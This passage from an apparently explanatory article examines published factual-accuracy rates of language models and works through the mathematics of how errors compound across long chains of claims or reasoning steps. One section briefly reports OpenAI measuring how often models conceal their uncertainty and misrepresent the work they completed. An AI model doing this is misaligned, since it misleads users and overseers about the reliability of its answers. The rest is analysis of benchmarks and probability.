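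The brief change to 2 percent doesn't look like chance either. Forlini reports that the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol changed at the same time, from 12.2 to 9.4 percent, and later changed back. New test runs would be unlikely to reproduce both original figures to the decimal, so OpenAI probably restored the old results. While the lower figures were up, Sol's rate was 4.7 times Astra's, which made Astra's lead over its predecessor look much larger.

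Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that the system card gives barely any details of the benchmark and omits even the number of test items. That number would help readers judge whether the change is due to chance. With 500 items and a true rate of about 3 percent, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, so chance could produce a gap of 2.2 points but rarely would. With 5,000 items, chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

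### Hard prompts in 2026

OpenAI's system cards for its 2026 models concentrate on difficult prompts. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 on user-flagged conversations and repeated the flagged error significantly less often. In August, it reported that an updated GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60 percent fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on each of three prompt sets: fact-heavy conversations, user-flagged conversations, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, made over 60 percent fewer on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30 percent fewer on the other two sets. In September, OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on user-flagged conversations, especially when both models had little time to reason.

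The difference between "slightly fewer" in July and "60 percent fewer" in August partly reflects different baselines. OpenAI compared the August model, an update, with GPT-5.5 Instant, the quick model that the update was about to replace in ChatGPT. Because the baselines differ, nobody can multiply the successive improvements to estimate how accurate Astra is.

A relative reduction in errors is also not enough to determine a model's accuracy. Cutting errors by 60 percent raises one model's accuracy from 95 to 98 percent, but another's from 80 to only 92 percent. Even the absolute error rates on such prompts would not establish how accurate a model is in ordinary use.

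To estimate how a model will behave in ordinary use, OpenAI now simulates its release in advance. It takes past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model write a new final reply to each, and uses a program to label problems in those replies. OpenAI predicted from such a simulation that GPT-5.6 Sol would conceal its uncertainty roughly 10 percent less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent the work it had completed roughly 30 percent less often. OpenAI describes the overall rate of fabricated facts as very low but admits that the program is less precise at recognising them.

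OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with the model's actual conversations. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, which is accurate enough to find a problem that has become several times more common but not to tell 98 percent accuracy from 97 percent.

### Hard questions answered from memory

AA-Omniscience tests models from many companies under the same conditions, without web access. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers, 68 percent. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11 percent. GPT-6 Astra was not in the top three on any of these measures.

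The figure most comparable to per-claim accuracy is the percentage of a model's attempted answers that are right. We can calculate it from the published scores if we ignore partially correct answers. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68 percent and a net score of 46, so it answered 68 − 46 = 22 percent of the questions wrongly. It therefore attempted 90 percent of the questions, and 76 percent of those answers (68 of 90) were right.

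For Gemini 4 Carbon, let c be the percentage of questions it answered correctly. Its wrong answers were 11 percent of the rest, so

c − 0.11 × (100 − c) = 54

This gives c ≈ 59, with wrong answers to about 5 percent of the questions. When Gemini 4 Carbon gave an answer, it was right about 93 percent of the time. It left many more questions unanswered than Claude Fable 5.1 did and gave only about a fifth as many wrong answers.

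Gemini 4 Argon must have been even more cautious. It was not in the top three, so its net score was at most 46. It therefore answered at most 48 percent of the questions correctly and at least 2 percent wrongly, and at most 96 percent of the answers it gave were right. A model that answers 60 percent of the questions correctly would need a hallucination rate of about 3 percent for 98 percent of its answers to be right.

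The questions are deliberately hard, so these results don't show how often the models are wrong in conversation. The scores do reflect more than memorised answers. Artificial Analysis has published some of the questions, which models could have seen in training, and kept others private. Across 86 models, the average net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points.

### Everyday questions from outside testers

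For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact independently tested leading chatbots on more ordinary questions, asking the same ones every day for ten weeks. Its staff graded repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. These questions ranged from simple factual queries to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff checked whether the answers were accurate, up to date, consistent, balanced and open about their sources and limits.

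The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main falsehoods that circulate about the more sensitive subjects. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in policy, and several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

A grader counting correct claims can easily miss that some are true elsewhere but don't apply to the user. Suppose a chatbot tells a user in Cardiff that a prescription costs a fixed charge, that some groups are exempt and that a prepayment certificate can save money. All three claims are true in England, so a grader using an English source would pass them. But prescriptions are free in Wales, so the answer is useless to this user.

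Full Fact also found a few clear failures of consistency, including a chatbot that abandoned an answer it had previously given coherently. A grader who saw only one day's answer could mark the chatbot right or wrong depending on the day. Asking each question repeatedly reveals this inconsistency, but 22 questions are far too few to distinguish 98 percent accuracy from 95 percent.

Accuracy also varies by language, which tests given only in English can't show. OpenAI had MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, professionally translated into 14 languages. It found that GPT-5.2 Thinking answered about 90 percent of the questions correctly in most of them, including 91.3 percent in Spanish. The model scored 88.0 percent in Swahili and 80.8 percent in Yoruba, so it made more than twice as many errors in Yoruba as in Spanish.

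### Where 98 percent lies in the range

The table shows the main rates on a common scale. The last two rows count answers to questions, and each answer is roughly one claim.

| Model | Date | Prompts | Web search | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | ChatGPT conversations | yes | 99.2% of claims |
| gpt-5-thinking | 2025 | biographies | yes | 99.0% of claims |
| gpt-5-thinking | December 2025 | ChatGPT conversations | yes | 98.9% of claims |
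| gpt-5-thinking | 2025 | LongFact, things or people | no | 98.6% of claims |
| gpt-5-thinking | 2025 | biographies | no | 96.3% of claims |
| gpt-5-thinking | August 2025 | ChatGPT conversations | yes | 95.5% of claims |
| gpt-5-main | August 2025 | ChatGPT conversations | yes | 90.4% of claims |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | AA-Omniscience | no | about 93% of answers given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | AA-Omniscience | no | about 76% of answers given |

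The models that reached 98 percent were reasoning models that either had web search or were writing about widely covered subjects. A model released since then would probably do at least as well on the same prompts, since OpenAI reports improvements on harder ones. For such a model, 98 percent is a reasonable and perhaps slightly pessimistic assumption for ordinary questions. It is too optimistic for a quick model without search, or for questions about obscure facts.

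Every figure above 98 percent comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models, and another language model graded the ChatGPT conversations. If a grader missed half of the false claims and never flagged a true one, a model that is right 98 percent of the time would score 99 percent.

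## How many false statements should one expect in a long chain?

With 98 percent accuracy per claim, an average of 2 percent of the claims in a long chain will be false. The chance that the chain contains no false claims also depends on whether errors tend to occur together.

### The expected number of false claims

If each claim has a 2 percent chance of being false, a chain of n claims contains 0.02n false claims on average, which is 2 in a chain of 100 claims and 20 in a chain of 1,000. This follows from scoring each claim 1 if it is false and 0 if it is true, so that the number of false claims is the sum of the scores. Each claim has an average score of 0.02, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. This rule holds even when the errors are not independent, such as when one error makes another more likely.

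Suppose a model writes 100 responses of 50 claims each and gets 2 percent of the 5,000 claims wrong. It makes 100 false claims, or one per response on average, but they could be spread evenly across the responses or concentrated in a few.

| Distribution of the 100 false claims | Responses with no false claim |
|---|---|
| One in every response | 0 |
| Independent of one another | about 36 |
| All in two responses, which are entirely false | 98 |

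Per-claim accuracy is 98 percent in every row, although a reader would have a very different experience in each case.

If some claims are more likely to be false than others, the expected number of false claims is the sum of each claim's chance of being false. Suppose a chain has 60 claims about a well-known subject, each with a 1 percent chance of being false, and 40 about an obscure one, each with a 10 percent chance. It contains 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 false claims on average. Applying the 2 percent rate to all 100 claims would give an expected number of only 2.

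### The chance of no false claims

If errors are independent, the chance that two claims are both true is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96 percent. Each further claim multiplies that chance by 0.98, so the chance that all n claims are true is 0.98 to the power n.

| Claims | Expected false claims | Chance of no false claim, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 50 | 1 | 36% |
| 100 | 2 | 13% |
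| 200 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 20 | about 2 in a billion |

At 98 percent accuracy per claim, the chance that a chain contains no false claims falls to half at about 34 claims, and roughly halves again with every further 34. ChatGPT's biographies in the 2023 study contained about 35 facts each, so a model with that accuracy would have about an even chance of writing one without an error.

Whether errors are independent also affects how far a single chain is likely to be from the average. If they are, a chain of 100 claims would contain exactly two false ones only 27 percent of the time, and five or more about 5 percent of the time. A chain of 1,000 claims would contain between 12 and 28 false ones about 95 percent of the time.

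Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, used the same formula to explain why small language models fail at puzzles with long solutions. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks has 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. With 98 percent accuracy per move and independent errors, a model would get every move right 53 percent of the time with five disks (31 moves), 8 percent with seven (127 moves) and about once in a billion attempts with ten (1,023 moves). Even with 99.9 percent accuracy, it would solve the ten-disk puzzle 36 percent of the time.

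The formula does not explain the results on this puzzle very well. The best model solved a one-disk puzzle, which takes a single move, but failed on every puzzle with two or more disks. Mannem and colleagues attribute this to errors that compound along the solution. But a two-disk puzzle takes only three moves, and a model with their assumed error rate of 5 percent per move would solve it 86 percent of the time. The model's actual error rate per move must have been much higher than 5 percent.

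Accuracy may also vary from step to step, as their results on another puzzle, Block World, suggest. The player rearranges stacks of labelled blocks, and the best model solved 84 percent of the puzzles with eight blocks, 84 percent with nine and 75 percent with ten. The shortest solutions averaged 9.2, 8.6 and 8.4 moves. If we ignore the model's chances to recover from a wasted move, the formula implies error rates of about 1.9, 2.0 and 3.4 percent per move. The ten-block solutions were no longer than the others, so if the drop is real, the moves must have become harder. With only 100 puzzles of each size, the drop could also be chance. When accuracy does vary between steps, we have to multiply the separate accuracies instead of raising one accuracy to a power.

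### The accuracy that a long chain needs

To find the accuracy needed for a given chance of no error, we can turn the formula around:

required accuracy per claim = (desired chance of no error)^(1/n)

| Claims | For a 50% chance of no error | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.3% | 98.95% | 99.90% |
| 100 | 99.31% | 99.895% | 99.990% |
| 1,000 | 99.931% | 99.989% | 99.9990% |

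To have a 90 percent chance of making no errors in a chain of 100 claims, a model can have an error rate of at most about one in 950. For 1,000 claims the limit is about one in 9,500, so a chain ten times as long needs an error rate about ten times as low. At 98 percent accuracy, a model has a 90 percent chance of making no errors only in chains of up to five claims.

In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive the same kind of threshold for a system that checks each step before it continues. For N steps and an acceptable chance of failure δ, the error rate among steps that pass the check must stay below 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N). Their hypothetical example has 100 steps and an error rate of at most 0.02 percent per accepted step, a hundredth of the 2 percent assumed here.

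They also use a simpler condition, that N times the error rate must be less than δ. This is slightly stricter than necessary when errors are independent, but it works however the errors are related. Every faulty chain contains at least one error, so the share of faulty chains can't exceed the average number of errors per chain. A model that gets 0.1 percent of its claims wrong averages 0.1 errors per hundred claims, so at most 10 percent of its hundred-claim chains can contain an error.

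For a chain of 1,000 claims to have a 90 percent chance of containing no error, a model can get no more than 0.0105 percent of its claims wrong. An error rate this low is very hard to measure. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model meets this limit, a tester would have to check about 28,000 independent claims and find no errors. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 percent of true claims would produce about 95 false alarms for every error the limit allows.

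### Clustered errors

A model's errors may be concentrated in a few responses, for instance because it has confused two people with the same name. Suppose nine responses in ten have an error rate of 0.5 percent per claim and one in ten has an error rate of 15.5 percent, with independent errors within each response. The average error rate is still 2 percent:

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 15.5% = 2%

But the chance that a 50-claim response contains no error is

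0.9 × 0.995^50 + 0.1 × 0.845^50 ≈ 0.70

or 70 percent, compared with 36 percent when every response has the same error rate. In percentage points, the gap is widest at about 100 claims, but the ratio between the two chances keeps growing with length.

| Claims in the response | Chance of no error, same error rate in every response | Chance of no error, clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 87% |
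| 50 | 36% | 70% |
| 100 | 13% | 55% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 33% |
| 1,000 | about 2 in a billion | 0.6% |

If error rates vary between responses of the same length, the share of responses with no false claims is higher than it would be if every response had the average rate. This follows from Jensen's inequality. Lowering the error rate from 2 to 0.5 percent raises the chance that a 50-claim response has no false claims from 36 to 78 percent. Raising the error rate from 2 to 15.5 percent lowers that chance by at most 36 points, because it can't go below zero, and only one response in ten has the higher rate.

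Clustering does not reduce the number of errors, though. A bad response of 50 claims contains nearly eight false ones on average, and the bad tenth of responses contains 78 percent of all false claims. A reader who finds one false claim in a response should therefore be much more suspicious of the rest, because in this example the chance that another claim is false rises from 2 percent to 12 percent.

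The last row of the table also depends on one error rate applying to all 1,000 claims. Suppose the chain instead consists of 20 separate passages of 50 claims, each with its own one-in-ten chance of being bad. Each passage has a 0.70 chance of containing no errors, so the chance that the whole chain contains none is 0.70 to the power 20, or about 0.08 percent. Clustering of errors within passages therefore raises the chance of an error-free chain much less when the chain covers many unrelated subjects than when a single misunderstanding would affect everything.

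### Claim and response error rates in ChatGPT

If a developer publishes an error rate per claim, an error rate per response and the number of claims per response, we can check whether the errors are independent. OpenAI published all three when it launched GPT-5, but its error rate per response counts only major errors.

The gpt-5-thinking model averaged 7.2 correct claims per response, and 4.5 percent of its claims were incorrect, so the average response contained about 7.5 claims (7.2 / 0.955). If the errors were independent, about 29 percent of responses (1 − 0.955^7.5) would contain at least one incorrect claim. The table compares this calculation with the reported rates for all four models.

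| Model | Claims per response | Responses with any error, if errors were independent | Responses with a major error, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 7.5 | 29% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 6.5 | 48% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 8.8 | 70% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 66% | 20.6% |

Clustering could produce a gap like this, and so could leaving out minor errors. For gpt-5-thinking, leaving out minor errors could account for the whole gap, but clustering alone plausibly can't. If errors weren't clustered at all and about one in seven was major, 4.8 percent of responses would contain a major error, exactly as reported. If instead every error was major, the model's roughly 0.34 false claims per response would all have to fall in 4.8 percent of responses, at about seven each. The average response contained only 7.5 claims, so nearly every claim in those responses would be false unless they were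 much longer than average.

Variation in length also makes a small difference. If half of the responses had 2 claims and half had 13, the average would still be 7.5, but 27 percent of responses would contain at least one error instead of 29 percent, assuming errors are independent.

OpenAI's December 2025 tests, whose results Aigazine reported, imply a minimum for the average number of claims per response. GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8 percent of its claims wrong, and 5.8 percent of its responses contained a major error. Each of those responses had at least one false claim, so the model made an average of at least 0.058 false claims per response. At an error rate of 0.8 percent, that requires an average of at least 7.25 claims per response. The average would be that low only if every error was major and no response contained two. It was probably a good deal higher, which fits OpenAI's explanation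 that response error rates are far higher than claim error rates because most responses contain many claims. If each response had 30 claims and errors were independent, about 21 percent of responses would contain an error of some size.

A cleaner test would count the same errors at both levels, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) does. It would also need the number of claims per response, which isn't in that system card's description of the method.

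The published improvements still allow a rough check. If errors are independent and responses stay the same length, the share of faulty responses can't fall by a larger proportion than the share of false claims, because a response with two errors is still faulty after one is removed. For example, if each response has 20 claims and the error rate per claim drops from 5 to 2 percent (a 60 percent reduction), the share of faulty responses drops from 64 to 33 percent (a 48 percent reduction).

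OpenAI reported in its announcement of the update that, on financial, medical and legal prompts, responses with a factual error were 68 percent less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. The system card gives a reduction of roughly 60 percent in "factual error rates" on similar prompts. If that is the rate per claim, the share of responses with an error fell by a larger proportion than the share of claims that were false. This could not happen if errors were independent and responses stayed the same length. The remaining errors could be more clustered, or the responses could contain fewer claims. Sol's responses were about a fifth shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's on OpenAI's general health benchmark, but slightly longer on the version for clinicians. This is weak evidence for clustering, because the 60 percent figure is rounded and may cover both kinds of rate, and the two sets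 of prompts may differ.

### Correlated errors and two meanings of "error rate"

Mannem and colleagues describe the product formula as an upper bound on the chance of success, because positive correlations "can only reduce the actual success rate". This seems to contradict the clustering example. By correlation, they mean that an error at one step makes the next step harder.

If the average error rate is held fixed, positively correlated errors raise, rather than lower, the chance that both steps of a two-step chain are right. Suppose that, averaged over all chains, each step is wrong 2 percent of the time. The chance that both are right is 0.98², or 96.04 percent, plus the covariance of the two errors, which is positive when the errors occur together more often than they would by chance. If the two steps are always right together or wrong together, the chance reaches 98 percent.

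Perhaps Mannem and colleagues mean the error rate of a model that has made no mistake so far. Suppose a model gets 2 percent of steps wrong when all earlier steps are correct, and 20 percent wrong after its first mistake. The chance that a 50-step chain has no errors is 0.98^50, or 36 percent. The 20 percent rate doesn't affect this chance, because it applies only to chains that already contain a mistake.

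The higher rate raises the average number of errors in the 50 steps from 1 to about 4.3, so a tester who pooled the steps of many such chains would measure an error rate of 8.6 percent. Putting that rate into the product formula would give a 1.1 percent chance that a chain has no errors, but the actual chance is 36 percent.

With this second meaning, a mistake that makes later steps harder does not change the chance of a flawless chain. Liu and colleagues use the same fact in their proof. They multiply the chance that the first step is right by the chance that the second is right given a correct first step, and so on. This is the chain rule of probability, which holds whether or not the steps are independent.

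The chance of success falls below the value given by the product formula only if the error rate rises even in chains that have been correct so far. Mannem and colleagues also mention this possibility, as a limit of their separate assumption that the error rate is the same at every step. For example, a model might become less accurate as a long solution moves further from the situations in its training data.

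Published accuracy rates for deployed models pool all claims, including those that follow an error. If error rates differ among responses of similar length, putting the pooled rate into the product formula will underestimate the share of responses without a false claim. A model with a pooled accuracy of 98 percent would then write 50 claims without an error more than 36 percent of the time, although it would still average one false claim per 50.

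## Does one false step make the conclusion false?

If errors are independent, there is a 13 percent chance that every claim is true in a chain of 100 claims at 98 percent accuracy. The conclusion can still be true when some of the claims are false. For example, a chain that wrongly describes the Eiffel Tower's wrought-iron frame as steel can still correctly conclude that the tower held the height record for 41 years. An error's effect depends on whether the conclusion relies on it and whether a later step corrects it.

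### The argument that long answers must fail

Some researchers have argued that language models can't reliably write long correct answers, because they produce them one token at a time. The best-known version comes from Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who then worked at Meta. In the slides for a lecture at MIT, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023), he pictures all possible sequences of tokens as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Each new token has a probability e of taking the model outside the correct part. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

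P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

which shrinks towards zero as n grows. LeCun calls such models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

This argument applies the product formula to tokens instead of claims. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, names three premises behind it: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. To apply the formula to a chain of reasoning, we also have to assume that every step is necessary. LeCun's 2024 slides, also titled *Objective-Driven AI*, repeat the argument without stating any of these premises. In *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025), he adds "assuming independence of errors".

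Independence is the least important of the four assumptions, since the formula holds without it if e is the chance of going wrong at a token when all earlier tokens were right. The assumption of a constant error rate matters more. If the error rate starts at 2 percent and is divided by the square of the step number, giving 0.5 percent at the second step and 0.22 percent at the third, the chance of no error never drops below 96.7 percent, however long the chain is.

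Whether a model can recover from a false step depends on what counts as a correct answer. Suppose a model writes that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, then notices the mistake and changes the date to 1889. If a correct answer can't contain any false statements, the answer became incorrect at "1899" and the correction can't fix it. If only the final answer matters, the mistake wasn't fatal, because the model could still reach a correct ending. Under this second definition, the error rate e covers only fatal errors, meaning those that leave no correct ending possible. Recovery from them is impossible by definition, but they may be much rarer than false statements, and a model's per-claim accuracy isn't enough to calculate their rate.

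There was good reason to expect that most errors would make the conclusion false, because models learn to write by imitating human text. In human commentary on a chess game, a statement that White has lost the queen is strong evidence that the queen is gone. A model that writes this by mistake will tend to continue as if it were true, since its training text contains few examples of a writer making such a mistake and then correcting it. The argument is weaker for reasoning models, which also learn by trial and reward. The math solutions analysed in *Thought Anchors* often included expressions of doubt or rechecking of earlier work, but we can't tell from this how many attempts at correction succeed.

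In *World Models* (2026), LeCun still advises scientists who want to build human-level AI not to work on language models. His reasons there have more to do with learning from video and other sensory data, and with planning by predicting the effects of actions.

### Are only a few tokens decisive?

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that most tokens hardly matter. They call a token "key" if getting it right depends on distant context or general knowledge, as in a factual claim or a logical connective. The other tokens, such as those that complete a common phrase, follow almost automatically from the text around them. With k key tokens and a separate error rate for each group, the formula becomes

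P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Arbuzov and colleagues expect e_non to approach zero as context accumulates, so k would determine how the chance of success changes with length. They suggest k may stop growing at some point, because even a book-length argument involves a limited number of critical decisions. The chance of success would then stop falling. If k instead grew with the logarithm of the length, the chance would fall as a power of the length, which is much slower than exponential decay.

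Their evidence does not establish any of this. Their main estimate, that about 9 percent of tokens are key, comes from a study of how many tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context, not of where models make errors. In "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889", a model needs no distant context to write the date, because it learned the date in training, yet the date is the sort of token it might get wrong.

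If key tokens were a fixed 9 percent of the text, the chance of a correct answer would still fall exponentially with length. Suppose key tokens have an error rate of 2 percent and the others are always right. An answer of 1,000 tokens has 90 key tokens and a 16 percent chance of being correct. With 10,000 tokens, 900 of them key, the chance is about one in 80 million. To avoid this, the share of key tokens has to shrink as the text gets longer, which Arbuzov and colleagues offer only as a hypothesis. Elsewhere, they say their framework predicts that the share is "small and stable", which would make the number of key tokens grow in proportion to length.

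The ordinary tokens would also have to be correct almost every time. At an error rate of one in 10,000, a run of 10,000 such tokens has only a 37 percent chance of containing no errors.

Arbuzov and colleagues also point to systems that compress a model's context by 99 percent and lose less than 1.5 percent in accuracy. They argue that such compression is possible only if k is limited. But these systems compress what the model reads, and a model that can work from a short summary may still have many chances to make mistakes while writing.

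On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, sampling several chains and taking the most common answer raised the score by 17.9 points. This gain is compatible with uniformly compounding errors, although Arbuzov and colleagues also argue that such errors would produce many failures instead of a more accurate majority. If each chain has a 37 percent chance of being right, as LeCun's formula gives for 100 tokens with a 1 percent error rate, and the wrong chains end in many different answers, the right answer will usually still get the most votes.

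Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that nobody has measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark. They are surely right that some tokens matter more than others, but they haven't shown how quickly accuracy falls with length. They also expect a mistake on a key token to have lasting effects, because the text that follows will be consistent with it. So their model still doesn't allow for recovery from errors on key tokens within a single chain.

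### A bound for questions with several steps

A more careful version of the pessimistic argument comes from Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA*. They study multi-hop questions, in which a model has to find one fact and use it to look for the next. A chain succeeds only if every hop gives the right result and follows from the one before. The chance of success is

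p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of getting that hop right when all earlier hops were right. This requires neither independence nor a constant error rate. If every p is at least 98 percent, a chain of four hops succeeds at least 92 percent of the time.

Wan and colleagues keep the premise that every step must succeed. Under this formula, a chain that goes wrong at the second hop counts as a failure even if it reaches the right answer at the fourth.

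To explain why the individual chances might be low, they use Fano's inequality, a result from information theory that sets a minimum error rate for anyone who must identify an answer from too little information. Let β be the amount of information needed to identify the answer and C the most that the model's output can carry, both in bits. If all possible answers are about equally likely, then

accuracy ≤ (C + 1) / β

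For example, picking one name out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. Someone who receives only 4 bits about the name can be right at most half of the time. Wan and colleagues assume that β grows with the length of the context and exponentially with the number of hops. Once β exceeds C + 1, the ceiling on accuracy falls below 100 percent and keeps dropping as β grows, a pattern they call the "accuracy cliff".

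Fano's inequality is a theorem, but it is hard to apply here. Wan and colleagues define β as the uncertainty about the answer that remains given the question and the context. In their test, the context contains all the evidence and so determines the answer, which makes β zero, and the bound doesn't limit accuracy. Even without any context, identifying a name from a list of 1,024 takes only 10 bits, and a few lines of reasoning can easily carry more. Wan and colleagues also assume that β grows with the number of hops. They fitted the formula's four constants to the results separately for each prompting method, so the good fit is weak evidence for the theory.

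Their measurements are more useful because they test whether the error rate is constant. The researchers gave Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, questions about invented people and companies and scored its answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the right answer. Reasoning step by step, it scored 0.98 on four-hop questions with a 500-token context, but only 0.09 with a 10,000-token context. It scored 0.96 on single-hop questions with the longer context. If each of the four hops had been that reliable, the model would have scored about 0.85. A step's accuracy on its own can therefore be a very poor guide to its accuracy within a chain.

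### Necessary steps

A step is necessary if the conclusion would have no support without it. LeCun's formula and the one by Wan and colleagues both treat every step as necessary, but many real answers contain examples, background and asides that the conclusion doesn't depend on.

If a chain of reasoning has 100 steps, each is 98 percent likely to be correct, and errors are independent, then all 100 steps will be correct only 13 percent of the time. A conclusion that depends on every step has full support only that often. If the conclusion depends on just ten of the steps, the figure is 0.98^10, or 82 percent, no matter how many other steps the chain contains.

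The other 90 steps, which are asides, can still contain errors. On average, 1.8 of them are false, and there is an 84 percent chance that at least one is. Most answers with a well-supported conclusion would therefore also include a false statement.

Some conclusions have more than one argument behind them. Suppose the 100 steps form two separate arguments of 50 steps each, and either one would be enough. Each argument has a 36 percent chance of being free of errors, so the chance that at least one is free of errors is

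1 − (1 − 0.364)² ≈ 0.60

or 60 percent. No single step is necessary in this case, since the other argument would still support the conclusion. The benefit disappears if both arguments rely on the same false belief.

### Chains that recover

A chain can also go wrong at a necessary step and get back on track. Miranda proposes a model in which the chain is either on track or in error. At each step, a chain on track goes wrong with probability e, and a chain in error gets back on track with probability r, the recovery rate.

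Let x be the chance that the chain is in error at a given step. It will be in error at the next step if it was in error and did not recover, or if it was on track and went wrong:

next x = x(1 − r) + (1 − x)e

In the long run, x stops changing. Setting the next x equal to x gives xr = (1 − x)e, and therefore

x = e / (e + r)

With e = 0.02 and r = 0.2, a chain is in error for 0.02 / 0.22, or about 9 percent, of its steps. Average spell lengths give the same result. A chain stays on track for an average of 50 steps (1 / 0.02) and stays in error for an average of five (1 / 0.2), so it is in error for 5 of every 55 steps.

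If the chain starts on track, x rises towards this value and levels off. The table shows the chance of being in error for several recovery rates when e is 2 percent.

| Recovery rate per step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 2% | 17% | 49% | 50% |
| 5% | 15% | 29% | 29% |
| 20% | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| 50% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

With no recovery, the model gives the same result as LeCun's formula. Even a recovery rate of 5 percent, at which an error lasts 20 steps on average, is enough to stop the decline.

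Recovery makes a correct conclusion more likely, but the earlier false statements remain in the chain. At a recovery rate of 20 percent, 91 percent of chains are on track after 100 steps. This includes 13 percent that never went wrong and 78 percent that went wrong at least once and recovered.

The e in this model also differs from the error rate that a grader would report. At a recovery rate of 20 percent, the chain spends 9 percent of its steps in error. If all of those steps were false, a grader would measure 91 percent accuracy. To measure at 98 percent, a chain with the same recovery rate could go wrong at only about 0.4 percent of the steps it takes while on track.

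The weakest assumption is that every error has the same chance of repair. A model may quickly correct a calculation that gives a negative length but never correct a misremembered date. Suppose one error in ten is permanent, so that each step has a 0.2 percent chance of introducing a permanent error. The share of chains free of permanent errors would then decay exponentially again, at a tenth of the original rate, falling to 82 percent after 100 steps and about 14 percent after 1,000.

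LeCun's argument therefore holds for permanent errors, but we don't yet know how common those are. To find out, Miranda proposes measuring how often models succeed on tasks of different lengths while a program checks their work, and seeing whether the exponential formula or the two-state model fits better. The program could be the proof checker Lean, which lets a model discard an invalid step and try again. Miranda's post reports no results from this experiment, and the 20 percent recovery rate used here is only an illustration.

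### Right answers from wrong steps

Losing its support does not make a conclusion false. Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, built a test that makes it possible to compare steps with answers. It has 967 questions of four hops each, together with the correct result of every hop. One question asks for a political party in the home country of the author of the play *Candida*. The party must have started as many years before 1968 as there are ways to choose a committee of three from seven candidates. The intended chain is:

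1. Bernard Shaw wrote *Candida*.
2. Shaw was a citizen of Ireland.
3. There are 35 possible committees.
4. The Irish party that dates from 1933, 35 years before 1968, is Fine Gael.

If a model attributes the play to Oscar Wilde, the answer is still Fine Gael, because Wilde was Irish too. In the multiple-choice version, the model doesn't need the first two steps, because all four options are parties in Ireland. It could also miscount the committees as 34, arrive at 1934 and still choose Fine Gael as the closest match. But if it counted 42 committees, it would arrive at 1926 and wrongly choose Fianna Fáil.

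Models can also get answers right by guessing. The best multiple-choice score that Gu and colleagues report is 73 percent, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with step-by-step reasoning. That score would result if the model answered about 64 percent of the questions correctly without guessing and picked at random among the four options on the rest, which would add another 9 percent. About one in eight of its right answers would then be lucky guesses.

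When the models had to write the answer themselves, even the best, Qwen3-Max, matched the reference answer exactly only 36 percent of the time. Guessing explains only part of the difference from the multiple-choice scores, because a correct answer worded differently from the reference doesn't count as an exact match. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's multiple-choice score from 55 to 73 percent but lowered its share of exact matches from 21 to 15 percent, probably because of how it phrased its answers.

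Gu and colleagues also found that models make more errors on later hops, which they attribute to errors spreading along the chain. Step-by-step reasoning helped less as the model lacked more of the required facts, and eventually it didn't help at all.

A right answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning when it is easier to guess. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions using chains of 100 necessary steps, with 98 percent accuracy per step, and answers at random whenever a chain contains an error. It would be right 57 percent of the time, but only 23 percent of its right answers would come from chains without errors. With ten necessary steps, it would be right 91 percent of the time, and 90 percent of its right answers would come from chains without errors.

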